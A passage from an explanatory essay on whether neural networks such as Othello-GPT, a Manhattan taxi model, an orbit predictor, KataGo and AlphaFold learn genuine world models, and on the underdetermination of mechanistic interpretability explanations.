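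Nanda and colleagues found signs of shortcuts too. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer of the network than the complete board does. Late in a game, most of the empty squares may be legal moves, so a rough rule could find them without the whole board. But altering a disc in these late positions changed the network's choices correctly, with about 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) interprets evidence like this as a sign of a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

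A model could carry information about the board in its internal values and still use a bag of heuristics as its mechanism. Thousands of patchy rules could together produce a correct board, just as a table and an adder could both run the alarm panel.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the features were very similar across models. These results make it unlikely that the internal representation of the board is a quirk of one network, but they don't show how any of the models computes it.

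### A taxi network and its map of Manhattan

A street map is a harder test because there are many more places to tell apart. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi journeys through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each journey listed the start, the destination and the directions taken, such as north then north-east. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks. When given pairs of places that were not in the training data, the networks produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

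Each network might contain a good map and use it to find its way, or it might have learned only which turns usually follow which. Counting legal turns is a poor way to tell which explanation is right. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the grid, but it will choose a legal column in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

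Better tests rely on equivalent states. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The "compression" test measures whether a network accepts the same continuations after both routes. The "distinction" test uses routes that end in different situations, and measures whether the network finds the continuations that are valid after one route but not the other. A perfect score on either test is 1.

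They also added detours. In the harsher version, they replaced some of a network's turns with the legal turn it had rated least likely, while making sure it could still reach the destination in time.

| Training journeys | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (share found) | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
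| Altered distances | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

Finally, they drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the routes from the random-walk network required streets that were labelled north-west but ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. To check whether a few random mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

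### A good map and a lost taxi

That conclusion was probably wrong for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a very accurate map in the network's internal values. From those values, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections at least nine times out of ten. They also tested whether the network used this information by changing its recorded position to a different intersection, one turn away from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then made the right turn for the new position in more than half of the trials.

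The network also represented how the streets connect. When Beckmann and colleagues put the signal for one intersection into the network and then gave it a legal turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases. They also found a "goal compass", a set of values that represents the direction of the destination. The taxi went north when they set the compass to north. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

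The network makes mistakes because it sometimes loses the taxi's position on the map. It has to store thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their signals overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Most of these errors still lead to a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar signals.

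The position signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still far from its destination. This happened in only 0.1% of training situations but in 5.4% of situations in Beckmann and colleagues' recreation of the test behind the reconstructed map. The start and destination in that test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network made an illegal turn in 8.5% of these journeys. At that rate, the 6,400 journeys that Vafa and colleagues used for their map would include more than 500 with an illegal turn. For their comparison map, they assumed that errors are independent, but a network that has lost track of the taxi's position may make several related errors in a row.

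Beckmann and colleagues also checked what the compression test had measured. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the network's internal values identified the correct shared intersection after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, when the continuations led into long and unusual journeys. Moving the destination farther away, which lengthened the continuations, lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still had the right position at the start of the continuation in nearly every case.

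If weak position signals cause the failures, strengthening them should help. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct signal after each turn, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence for their explanation, but the scores that are still low suggest that something else is also wrong or that the repair was incomplete.

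The networks trained on more direct routes are different. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections, and changing the recorded position rarely had the right effect, so this network probably lacks a good map. It failed the detour test too, so an observer can't tell from a failed detour whether a network has a bad map or has a good one and loses its place.

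Researchers had already suspected that the original tests mixed up different abilities. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested only pairs of places that required no longer planning than in training, so that failures would be more likely to come from the model's map than from its planning.

The training data seem to matter most. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests, while the version trained on championship games did badly. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves, the random-game version continued almost perfectly and the championship version failed at once. Expert players and efficient taxi drivers avoid most possible situations, so records of their games and trips leave out much of how the board or the city works.

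### The orbit network and Newton's law

Researchers can also test whether a network uses what it has learned when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of later positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

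A network could predict a planet's orbit as Isaac Newton did, by working out the force on the planet and how that force changes its motion. It could also fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along it, like Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before anyone had a theory of gravity. Or it could use different rules for different kinds of orbit.

Vafa and colleagues designed a test of the network's inductive bias, which is the way a learning system fills in the gaps when its examples leave several answers open. They explain the simplest version with a walker on a line of five positions, who can step left, step right or stay put:

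1. Train a network on long lists of legal steps.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Continue the training with a small set of walks, each with the label of the position where it ends.
4. See how the network labels other walks.

If the network relies on position, it should give the same label to walks that end in the same place, and often give different labels to walks that end in different places. The second check is needed because a network that labels everything 0 would pass the first. Repeating the test with new random labels shows whether the network is using position or a rule that happened to fit one set of labels.

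A transformer trained to predict steps predicted legal ones 100% of the time. But on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored only 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart.

For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each based on a simple function of this state, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often made similar predictions for solar systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in similar states.

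They then trained the network to predict gravitational forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. From these predictions, a program that searches for formulas produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's. When they gave a simpler method the true state, the program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions.

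The poor force predictions are stronger evidence than the strange formulas. A search that returns the cosine of a cosine has probably found no good formula, so we shouldn't treat its results as laws that the network follows.

A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so one objection is that it's unfair to expect the network to infer a force that depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues had largely dealt with this. For our solar system, they scaled the forces so that only their relative sizes mattered. For the formulas, they gave the network two correct forces from each system in the test, which left only the effect of distance to work out. The network also did badly in a version with two bodies of similar mass, whose motion reveals much more about their masses.

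### Kepler or Newton

The force test showed that the network had not learned to use Newton's law, but it didn't show what the network had learned instead. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found one problem in how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the solar system. The trained network had recovered the order of the bins only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a network without accurate positions can't work out accurate distances or forces.

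Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates, with a little random noise in the earlier positions so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and probed its internal values for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | How well the values give the force (R²) | How well they give the ellipse (R²) |
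|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with two positions looks like Newton's method, and the one with 100 looks like Kepler's. A little algebra makes the first result less surprising. For a short time step Δt, the laws of motion give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The two positions supply everything needed to predict the next one except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that can use only these two positions can therefore hardly make the prediction without calculating something equivalent to the force. The short memory rules out most alternatives to this calculation, although Liu and colleagues call it a minimal assumption.

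The network with the longer memory also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by score would have picked the one that used Kepler's method. Both groups left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit in their data was an ellipse and could be predicted without Newton's method. A natural next test would be to train networks on planets that disturb each other's orbits.

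Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive-bias test to Othello and found that the networks did not rely much on the board when they learned new labels. For example, a trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one. A network can contain the board and use it to choose moves without relying on it when learning something new from a few examples, so this result need not conflict with the experiments on Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tend to group boards by their legal moves. When they trained networks to draw the board, the legal moves on an incorrect drawing often matched those on the true board. The Manhattan network also groups intersections by their legal turns, as Beckmann and colleagues found, but it still tells nearly all of them apart.

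### Go programs and circular groups

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The program KataGo plays better than the best professionals. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that researchers trained to beat KataGo. These adversaries generally play rather badly, but the successful one wins nearly all its games by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. An expert who analysed the games found that KataGo typically built a seemingly unbeatable lead and then lost the whole ring, although a person could easily have seen the trap and saved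 the stones. When KataGo won, it had usually captured some of the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another of its groups.

There are at least two ways to explain how KataGo could play so well and still fall for this. It might have a general method for deciding whether a group is safe, but make mistakes when a group is large and complicated. Or it might have learned signs of safety that are reliable for ordinary shapes but misleading for rings. For example, if the network passes information about empty points from stone to stone, it might count the same points twice once the information has travelled all the way around a ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this kind struggle to judge circular groups and noted that such groups are normally very rare. In either case, their rarity would explain why ordinary training had not corrected the problem.

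KataGo's losses to the adversary are consistent with both explanations. A better test would use pairs of nearly identical positions, with a group that forms a closed ring in one and has a gap in the other. If KataGo misjudged only the closed rings, size and complexity could not be the cause.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested attempts to repair the weakness. These included versions of KataGo that had trained on positions with circular groups or against a series of adversaries. They also tested a transformer, a different type of network that can connect distant points on the board directly. Some of these systems could resist the known attack, but new adversaries beat all of them, mostly by using circular groups again. Since the transformer had the same weakness, the passing of information only from neighbour to neighbour can't fully explain it.

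Even professional Go players occasionally overlook a simple capture. Comparing them with KataGo isn't entirely fair to the program, because its network doesn't change between games, while a person who has lost a ring of stones once can be more careful in the next game. KataGo's losses could be attributed to performance rather than competence if it played correctly after a reasonable chance to learn. But the retrained versions had that chance, with far more examples than a person would need, and new adversaries still beat them. Human experts, by contrast, learned the adversary's method well enough to beat strong programs without a computer's help.

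### Proteins and the molecules that bind to them

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. A protein usually settles into a shape with low energy, so a program could predict the shape by learning how energy depends on shape and searching for a low point. But AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch, they often change together over the course of evolution, so these sequences contain clues about which parts of the protein are close together. AlphaFold might rely on these clues, and on its memory of similar proteins, without having learned anything general about energy.

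James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested AlphaFold in 2022 by giving it a protein sequence and a candidate shape but no related sequences. It was very good at distinguishing accurate candidates from inaccurate ones. According to *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022), they found that AlphaFold can learn a highly accurate energy function and uses evolutionary information from related sequences to find a low-energy shape. On this view, AlphaFold can recognise a good shape without related sequences but usually needs them to guide its search.

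The test shows that AlphaFold doesn't depend entirely on related sequences. It's weaker evidence that AlphaFold has learned about energy, because a program that had learned only what typical proteins look like could also pick out the better candidates. Proteins with two stable shapes might help test this, since a good energy function should give a low value to both. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) argues that such proteins expose weaknesses in the program.

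Newer programs, including AlphaFold3, also predict where a smaller molecule, such as a drug, will attach to a protein. They do well on standard tests. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in 80.5% of cases on one of them, and in 93.2% when it received the location of the binding site. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and most atoms are one to three ångströms across.)

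A program could get these results by learning how atoms attract and repel each other, or by memorising where similar molecules attach to similar proteins. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested these explanations by changing the proteins in ways that should alter the result. In one kind of test, they replaced the amino acids that line a binding site. Small replacements remove much of what holds the molecule in place, and bulky ones fill the space it had occupied. The programs still often put the molecule in almost the same position. Masters and colleagues conclude that the predictions diverge significantly from the expected physics and that the programs may have overfitted to their training data.

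A defender could reply that these programs have to put the molecule somewhere and have no way to indicate that it no longer binds. Their errors would then be failures of performance, like the forced choices that Firestone described for image classifiers. This reply is fairly convincing when the replacements are small, because the old position may be as good a guess as any. It is less convincing when they are bulky, since a program with a good model of physics should at least avoid the space they now fill.

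*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* supports the idea that memory is important. It found that the programs' performance was strongly related to a test case's similarity to their training data, on every measure of success used. This alone doesn't show that the programs haven't learned physics, because any learning system might do worse on unfamiliar cases. The tests with altered binding sites provide more specific evidence.

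These results don't contradict the finding about AlphaFold's energy function. Roney and Ovchinnikov used an earlier program, AlphaFold2, to study the shapes of single proteins, while Masters and colleagues studied binding, for which there is much less training data. A program could have learned a good approximation of the energy of folded proteins and a poor one of how they bind other molecules. There is also evidence that AlphaFold2's predictions are useful beyond matching known shapes. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* notes that researchers who searched for new binding molecules did about as well with AlphaFold2's predicted shapes as with experimental ones, possibly because the predictions sometimes represent other low-energy shapes that the protein can take.

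### Which tests separated the explanations

A low score outside the usual task is informative only if the competing explanations predict different scores. Some of the most striking failures did little to separate them:

| System | Test that helped to separate the explanations | Test that mainly lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Removing a quarter of the games; altering a disc | Learning new labels for boards |
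| Manhattan network | Changing or strengthening the recorded position | Detours; the reconstructed street map |
| Orbit network | Probing for forces and ellipses | Predicting forces |
| KataGo | Changing the type of network, for one explanation only | Playing against the adversary |
| Protein predictors | Ranking shapes without related sequences; altering binding sites | Unfamiliar proteins and molecules |

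Forcing a taxi off its route changes the length of the journey, the distance to the destination and how unusual the route is, and a network can fail because of any of these changes. Changing only the network's recorded position is more like Pfungst's experiments, in which he moved his head and kept everything else about the question the same. Putting bulky amino acids in a binding site is a similar test, and researchers need only the program's predictions to run it.

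However, the experiments that best identified what the Othello, Manhattan and orbit networks had learned required access to the networks' internal values.

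## Whether looking inside settles the matter

An engineer can examine directly how a neural network works, whereas Pfungst had to guess from the horse's answers. The network is a file of numbers, and she can read all of them, change any of them and run the network again. Researchers have had some of their clearest successes with this approach on networks that do simple sums.

### The clock and the pizza

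If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this kind of addition, with 59 numbers instead of 12. They looked closely at two networks that gave the right answers. Inside both, the numbers lay around circles, like the hours on a clock face, but the networks used these positions differently.

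One network added the angles. On an ordinary clock each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, and 1 is at 30°. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(300° + 90°) = cos 300° × cos 90° − sin 300° × sin 90° ≈ 0.87 ≈ cos 30°

The formula multiplies values that come from the first number by values that come from the second. A transformer can do this with attention, the part of the network that sets how much weight each input gets. A team led by Neel Nanda had already found this procedure in a similar network, and Zhong and colleagues call it the clock.

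In their other network, Zhong and colleagues had fixed the attention, so it couldn't multiply in this way. It found the point halfway between the two positions instead. For sums that come to 1, the midpoints are as follows, on a clock face with a radius of 1:

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | half past twelve | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | half past twelve | 0.71 |
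| 10 + 3 | half past twelve | 0.26 |
| 9 + 4 | half past six | 0.26 |
| 8 + 5 | half past six | 0.71 |
| 7 + 6 | half past six | 0.97 |

All six midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line, so the lines divide the face into thin slices, and the network only has to work out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in. The directions in the table are at 15° and 195°. Doubling 15° gives 30°, the position of 1, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same position after a full turn. The network can approximate the doubling by taking absolute values, which is easy for ReLU units. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the pizza.

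The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 and the midpoint of 9 and 3 are both the centre, which is on every line, although 10 + 4 comes to 2 and 9 + 3 comes to 12. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of nearly opposite numbers are still close to the centre. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers far apart on one circle may be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the clock network got them all right.

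The two procedures also produce different scores. Each network scores every possible answer and picks the highest. If a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza method is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the right answer scores 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The clock method gives it a score of 1 both times. Zhong and colleagues measured this difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the right answer's score depends mainly on how far apart the two added numbers are. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. An observer who saw the scores as well as the final answers could therefore have told the networks apart without looking inside them,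 but only if someone had already thought of the pizza method.

Gradually strengthening the attention produced a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock, and some networks in between may have mixed the two. Many networks used neither. By a strict standard, only 34% of the single-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of this task, including this study, but researchers may just have studied the networks with lines and more complicated curves less.

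The clock and the pizza differ only in how they work. Like the thermostat's control unit, either could be used for something else, such as transposing the twelve notes of the musical scale.

### One procedure or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure, and that this procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about remainders.

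For the sum 10 + 3 on a clock, the theorem lets us work with remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. When divided by 3, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 0, so the answer must leave 1. When divided by 4, they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Since 5 leaves 1 when divided by 4, the answer must too. The only number from 1 to 12 that leaves 1 both times is 1.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use a looser version, in which a unit responds to a group of neighbouring numbers on one of the circles. Each circle has the numbers in a different order, so each narrows the answer down to a different group, and after a few circles one number stands out. The researchers found this pattern in networks of both designs and in simpler networks without attention. In many of these, they could replace the units with simple waves without losing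 accuracy.

McCracken and colleagues accept that the networks may carry out this procedure in very different ways. They compare it to a standard search algorithm, which one programmer might write with a linked list and another with a queue. In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of circuits and grouped together all the units that contribute to the same representation. They conclude that the two designs have geometrically equivalent representations and don't use different algorithms after all.

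The number of mechanisms here depends on how much detail a description includes. There is one mechanism if the description mentions only the overlapping groups of neighbours, and there are at least two if it also specifies whether the network multiplies or averages. If it lists every weight, there are about as many mechanisms as networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in this field still have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

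The choice depends on what someone wants to know. Predicting which sums will fail if part of the network breaks requires knowing about the midpoints, because removing circles damages the pizza network's answers for particular distances between the numbers and doesn't affect the clock network's answers. This difference doesn't matter for predicting how many circles a network will need for a larger set of numbers. According to McCracken and colleagues, the number of circles grows roughly as the logarithm of the size of the set in both kinds of network.

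### Many circuits in one small network

Researchers can agree on how much detail to include and still find more than one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively and checked whether the usual tests would rule out all but one explanation.

The task was "exclusive or" (XOR), answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A hall light with a switch at each end works like this. The network had two inputs, two layers of three units, and one output. An explanation had to be a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, together with the units that carry them out.

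They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the whole job. To test a circuit, they removed everything else and checked that the circuit still gave the right answers. In one network, 85 circuits passed. They then read each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every unit in it, and accepted a reading if the gates fitted the units' values. The average circuit had about 536 acceptable readings, for a total of 45,543.

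They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that hold its intermediate steps. For example, one way to calculate XOR is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Suppose we think that a certain unit holds the answer to "are both on?". We can test this with a swap:

1. Run the network with both inputs on and record the unit's value.
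2. Run it again with only one input on, but replace the unit's value with the recorded one.
3. Check the output. The algorithm would now find that at least one input is on and that both are on, so it would answer "no", and the network should too.

A perfect score requires the network to match the algorithm for every such pair of runs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network, but found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to the network's units with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

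Some of these explanations are hardly rivals. In another network trained on the same task, one circuit had 24 readings. Two of them differ only in what the final gate would do if both of the units feeding it were off, which never happens with any of the four possible inputs. Other readings differ over a unit whose value is lowest when both inputs are on, higher when neither is, and highest when exactly one is. The unit stands for "not both" if we draw the line between "off" and "on" below the middle value, and for "exactly one" if we draw it above.

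The disagreement over the final gate is ordinary underdetermination. An experimenter might resolve it by forcing off both units that feed the gate and watching the output. But no test will show where the line between "off" and "on" really is in a unit with three levels. The researchers already have every weight, so they have no hidden fact left to discover. This looks like a small and fairly harmless case of indeterminacy, which arises because they insisted on describing the unit as either on or off.

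Other disagreements matter more, such as when two explanations place the same step in different units. Someone who wants to change the network's behaviour by editing it would then edit different units depending on which explanation they followed.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different sizes. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and the units from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

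Another of their experiments comes close to directly testing the narrowing thesis about mechanisms. They kept the network the same size and trained it to calculate between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and did not clearly change after that. The results therefore fit the thesis fairly well for networks of a fixed size. But engineers usually give a system more units when they want it to do more, and in these experiments adding units greatly increased the number of explanations.

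### When any mapping is allowed

According to causal abstraction, a network carries out an algorithm if the network's internal values can be mapped to the algorithm's steps so that changing a value has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding step.

The swap test checks for this relation. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which take weighted sums of the network's values, but the definition doesn't require this limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without it, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that does the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different internal values, that each layer can still produce every possible output, and that the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's steps.

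This is roughly because the internal values then uniquely identify the input. A mapping of unlimited complexity can use them to look up whatever the algorithm would have calculated from that input. The mapping then performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform, much as the key of a one-time pad can turn a coded text into any message of the same length.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this on real language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Their candidate algorithm checks whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then picks the other person. With a complex enough mapping, this algorithm got a perfect score on the swap test in untrained networks, which had random weights and couldn't do the task.

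Linear mappings gave more believable results. In the largest model, their scores roughly followed the model's own performance during training and were nearly perfect only after full training.

The complex mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names, but scored low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on different names from those used to find them. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. The perfect mapping is like Block's lookup table for conversation in this respect.

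### Putnam's rock

Philosophers had a similar dispute in the 1980s and 1990s about when a physical object implements a computation. Putnam argued that even a rock implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's argument with a machine that alternates between states A and B. Over seven minutes, light and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can call all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "a", and the rest "b". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, matching the machine's sequence. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. If having a mind were a matter of carrying out the right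 automaton, the rock would have one. Putnam didn't believe that rocks have minds, and took this result as a reason to reject that theory of the mind.

Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the machine. The rule "A leads to B" also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that Putnam had not labelled. The machine might also have rules for states C and D, which didn't come up that day, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. The clockwork timer has a similar fault, because it ignored its input.

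Chalmers shows that requiring the right behaviour in other circumstances isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence of states dependable, and the dial supplies spare states for C and D. Any such object satisfies the stricter definition for every automaton without inputs. Chalmers therefore turns to automata that have inputs and whose states consist of several parts. He requires each part to correspond to a separate part of the object, which is a much harder condition to meet.

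In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program, which is a weaker version of Putnam's claim. This may be enough for an argument about minds, if it seems strange that someone's experience should depend on things that never happened. But an account of a system's mechanism has to explain what the system would do with other inputs, so matching one run isn't enough.

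Chalmers's reply works well against anyone who treats a neural network like the rock. Méloux and colleagues could give their network all four inputs and swap values between runs, so a set of labels that fitted only one run would fail. Yet the 159 matches held under every swap. The philosopher Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow a single system to implement several complex automata at the same time. The XOR network seems to be a small real example of something similar.

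The reply is less effective against unrestricted mappings, because the swap test already covers what would have happened with other values, and the theorem covers every possible input. The condition about separate parts does more to rule these mappings out. When Sutter and colleagues required each step of an algorithm to have its own units, without any further transformation, the scores were generally lowest. But this condition may rule out too much, because networks often spread one piece of information over many units, or use one unit for several things.

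Some critics of Putnam object that his states "a" and "b" are unnatural collections. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Researchers who allow only linear mappings rely on a very similar objection.

### Choosing between explanations

Allowing only linear mappings rules out most of the absurd results, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found information stored in other ways. The restriction can also hide information, as in Othello-GPT, where a linear probe missed the board until researchers thought of the right variables. In the experiment with names, linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. A restriction also doesn't guarantee a single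 explanation. When Méloux and colleagues allowed only simple ranges of values in particular units of the XOR network, thousands of explanations remained.

Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues report that this didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they question whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit. Researchers would also have to weigh complexity against accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this. Even if there were one, training might not favour the simplest mechanism, just as Heyes doubted that evolution does.

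Another response is to accept several explanations. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and use whichever is more convenient. If every explanation of a network predicts its behaviour and shows how to change it, an engineer may not need to choose. But anyone who takes this view can no longer say that the network uses one algorithm rather than another. Explanations that have agreed so far may also disagree in a new situation, just as the 100 copies of BERT disagreed on the swapped sentences.

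*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises causal abstraction for treating a match as all or nothing, since explanations can be partly right, and suggests measuring how close the match is. This would help researchers compare imperfect explanations, but it wouldn't help with the XOR network, where thousands of explanations were perfect by the usual tests.

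Testing explanations on new interventions seems the most promising response. Researchers would have to settle on an explanation first, then use it to predict the effects of changes they hadn't used to find it. This is how Sutter and colleagues identified the mappings that failed on new names, and how Zhong and colleagues could check the pizza algorithm by removing circles. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly want researchers to describe mechanisms precisely enough to produce testable hypotheses, and propose five principles for inferring them.

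This approach requires many experiments, and it can't separate explanations that imply the same result for every change anyone could make. Some changes also force a network into a state it would never enter on its own. If we switched off both units that feed the XOR network's final gate, we would learn how the gate responds to that combination, but this might have little to do with how the network normally calculates its answer.

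Recording a system's inner activity is much easier than changing it, but it is not always enough to identify the right explanation. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes tests on a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit the researchers knew. When models had to predict the fish's neural activity from its past activity alone, the researchers could not identify the true model using the usual measures of error. A constant sensory input kept the average activity steady, so predicting no change gave a very low error.

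## What can be ascribed to a limited system

Someone who has read every weight in a network may still be left with thousands of explanations of how it works. People who know this nevertheless say that KataGo knows a great deal about Go. One way to defend them is to argue from the range of things a system can do:

1. The system performs well over a certain range of tasks and situations.
2. Few internal models could produce such good performance over the whole range.
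3. Those few all include a grasp of the subject.
4. So the system has a grasp of the subject, and in that sense knows it.

The argument doesn't really need the word "few", because it depends on whether any of the remaining internal models lacks a grasp of the rule. Infinitely many circuits could run an alarm panel that sounds when at least two detectors are on, but every one of them has to respond differently to one active detector than to two. If that is all we mean by a grasp of the rule, the panel has it. By contrast, there were only two main explanations of KataGo's trouble with circular groups, but on one of them it has no general method for telling whether a group is safe. Testing a system on a wide range of tasks helps because it tends to eliminate the models that lack the grasp.

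"Internal model" also has to mean the same thing in steps 2 and 3. For example, the theorem about general agents is a result about world models. Anyone who concludes from it that an agent reasons with transition probabilities has switched to a claim about mechanism.

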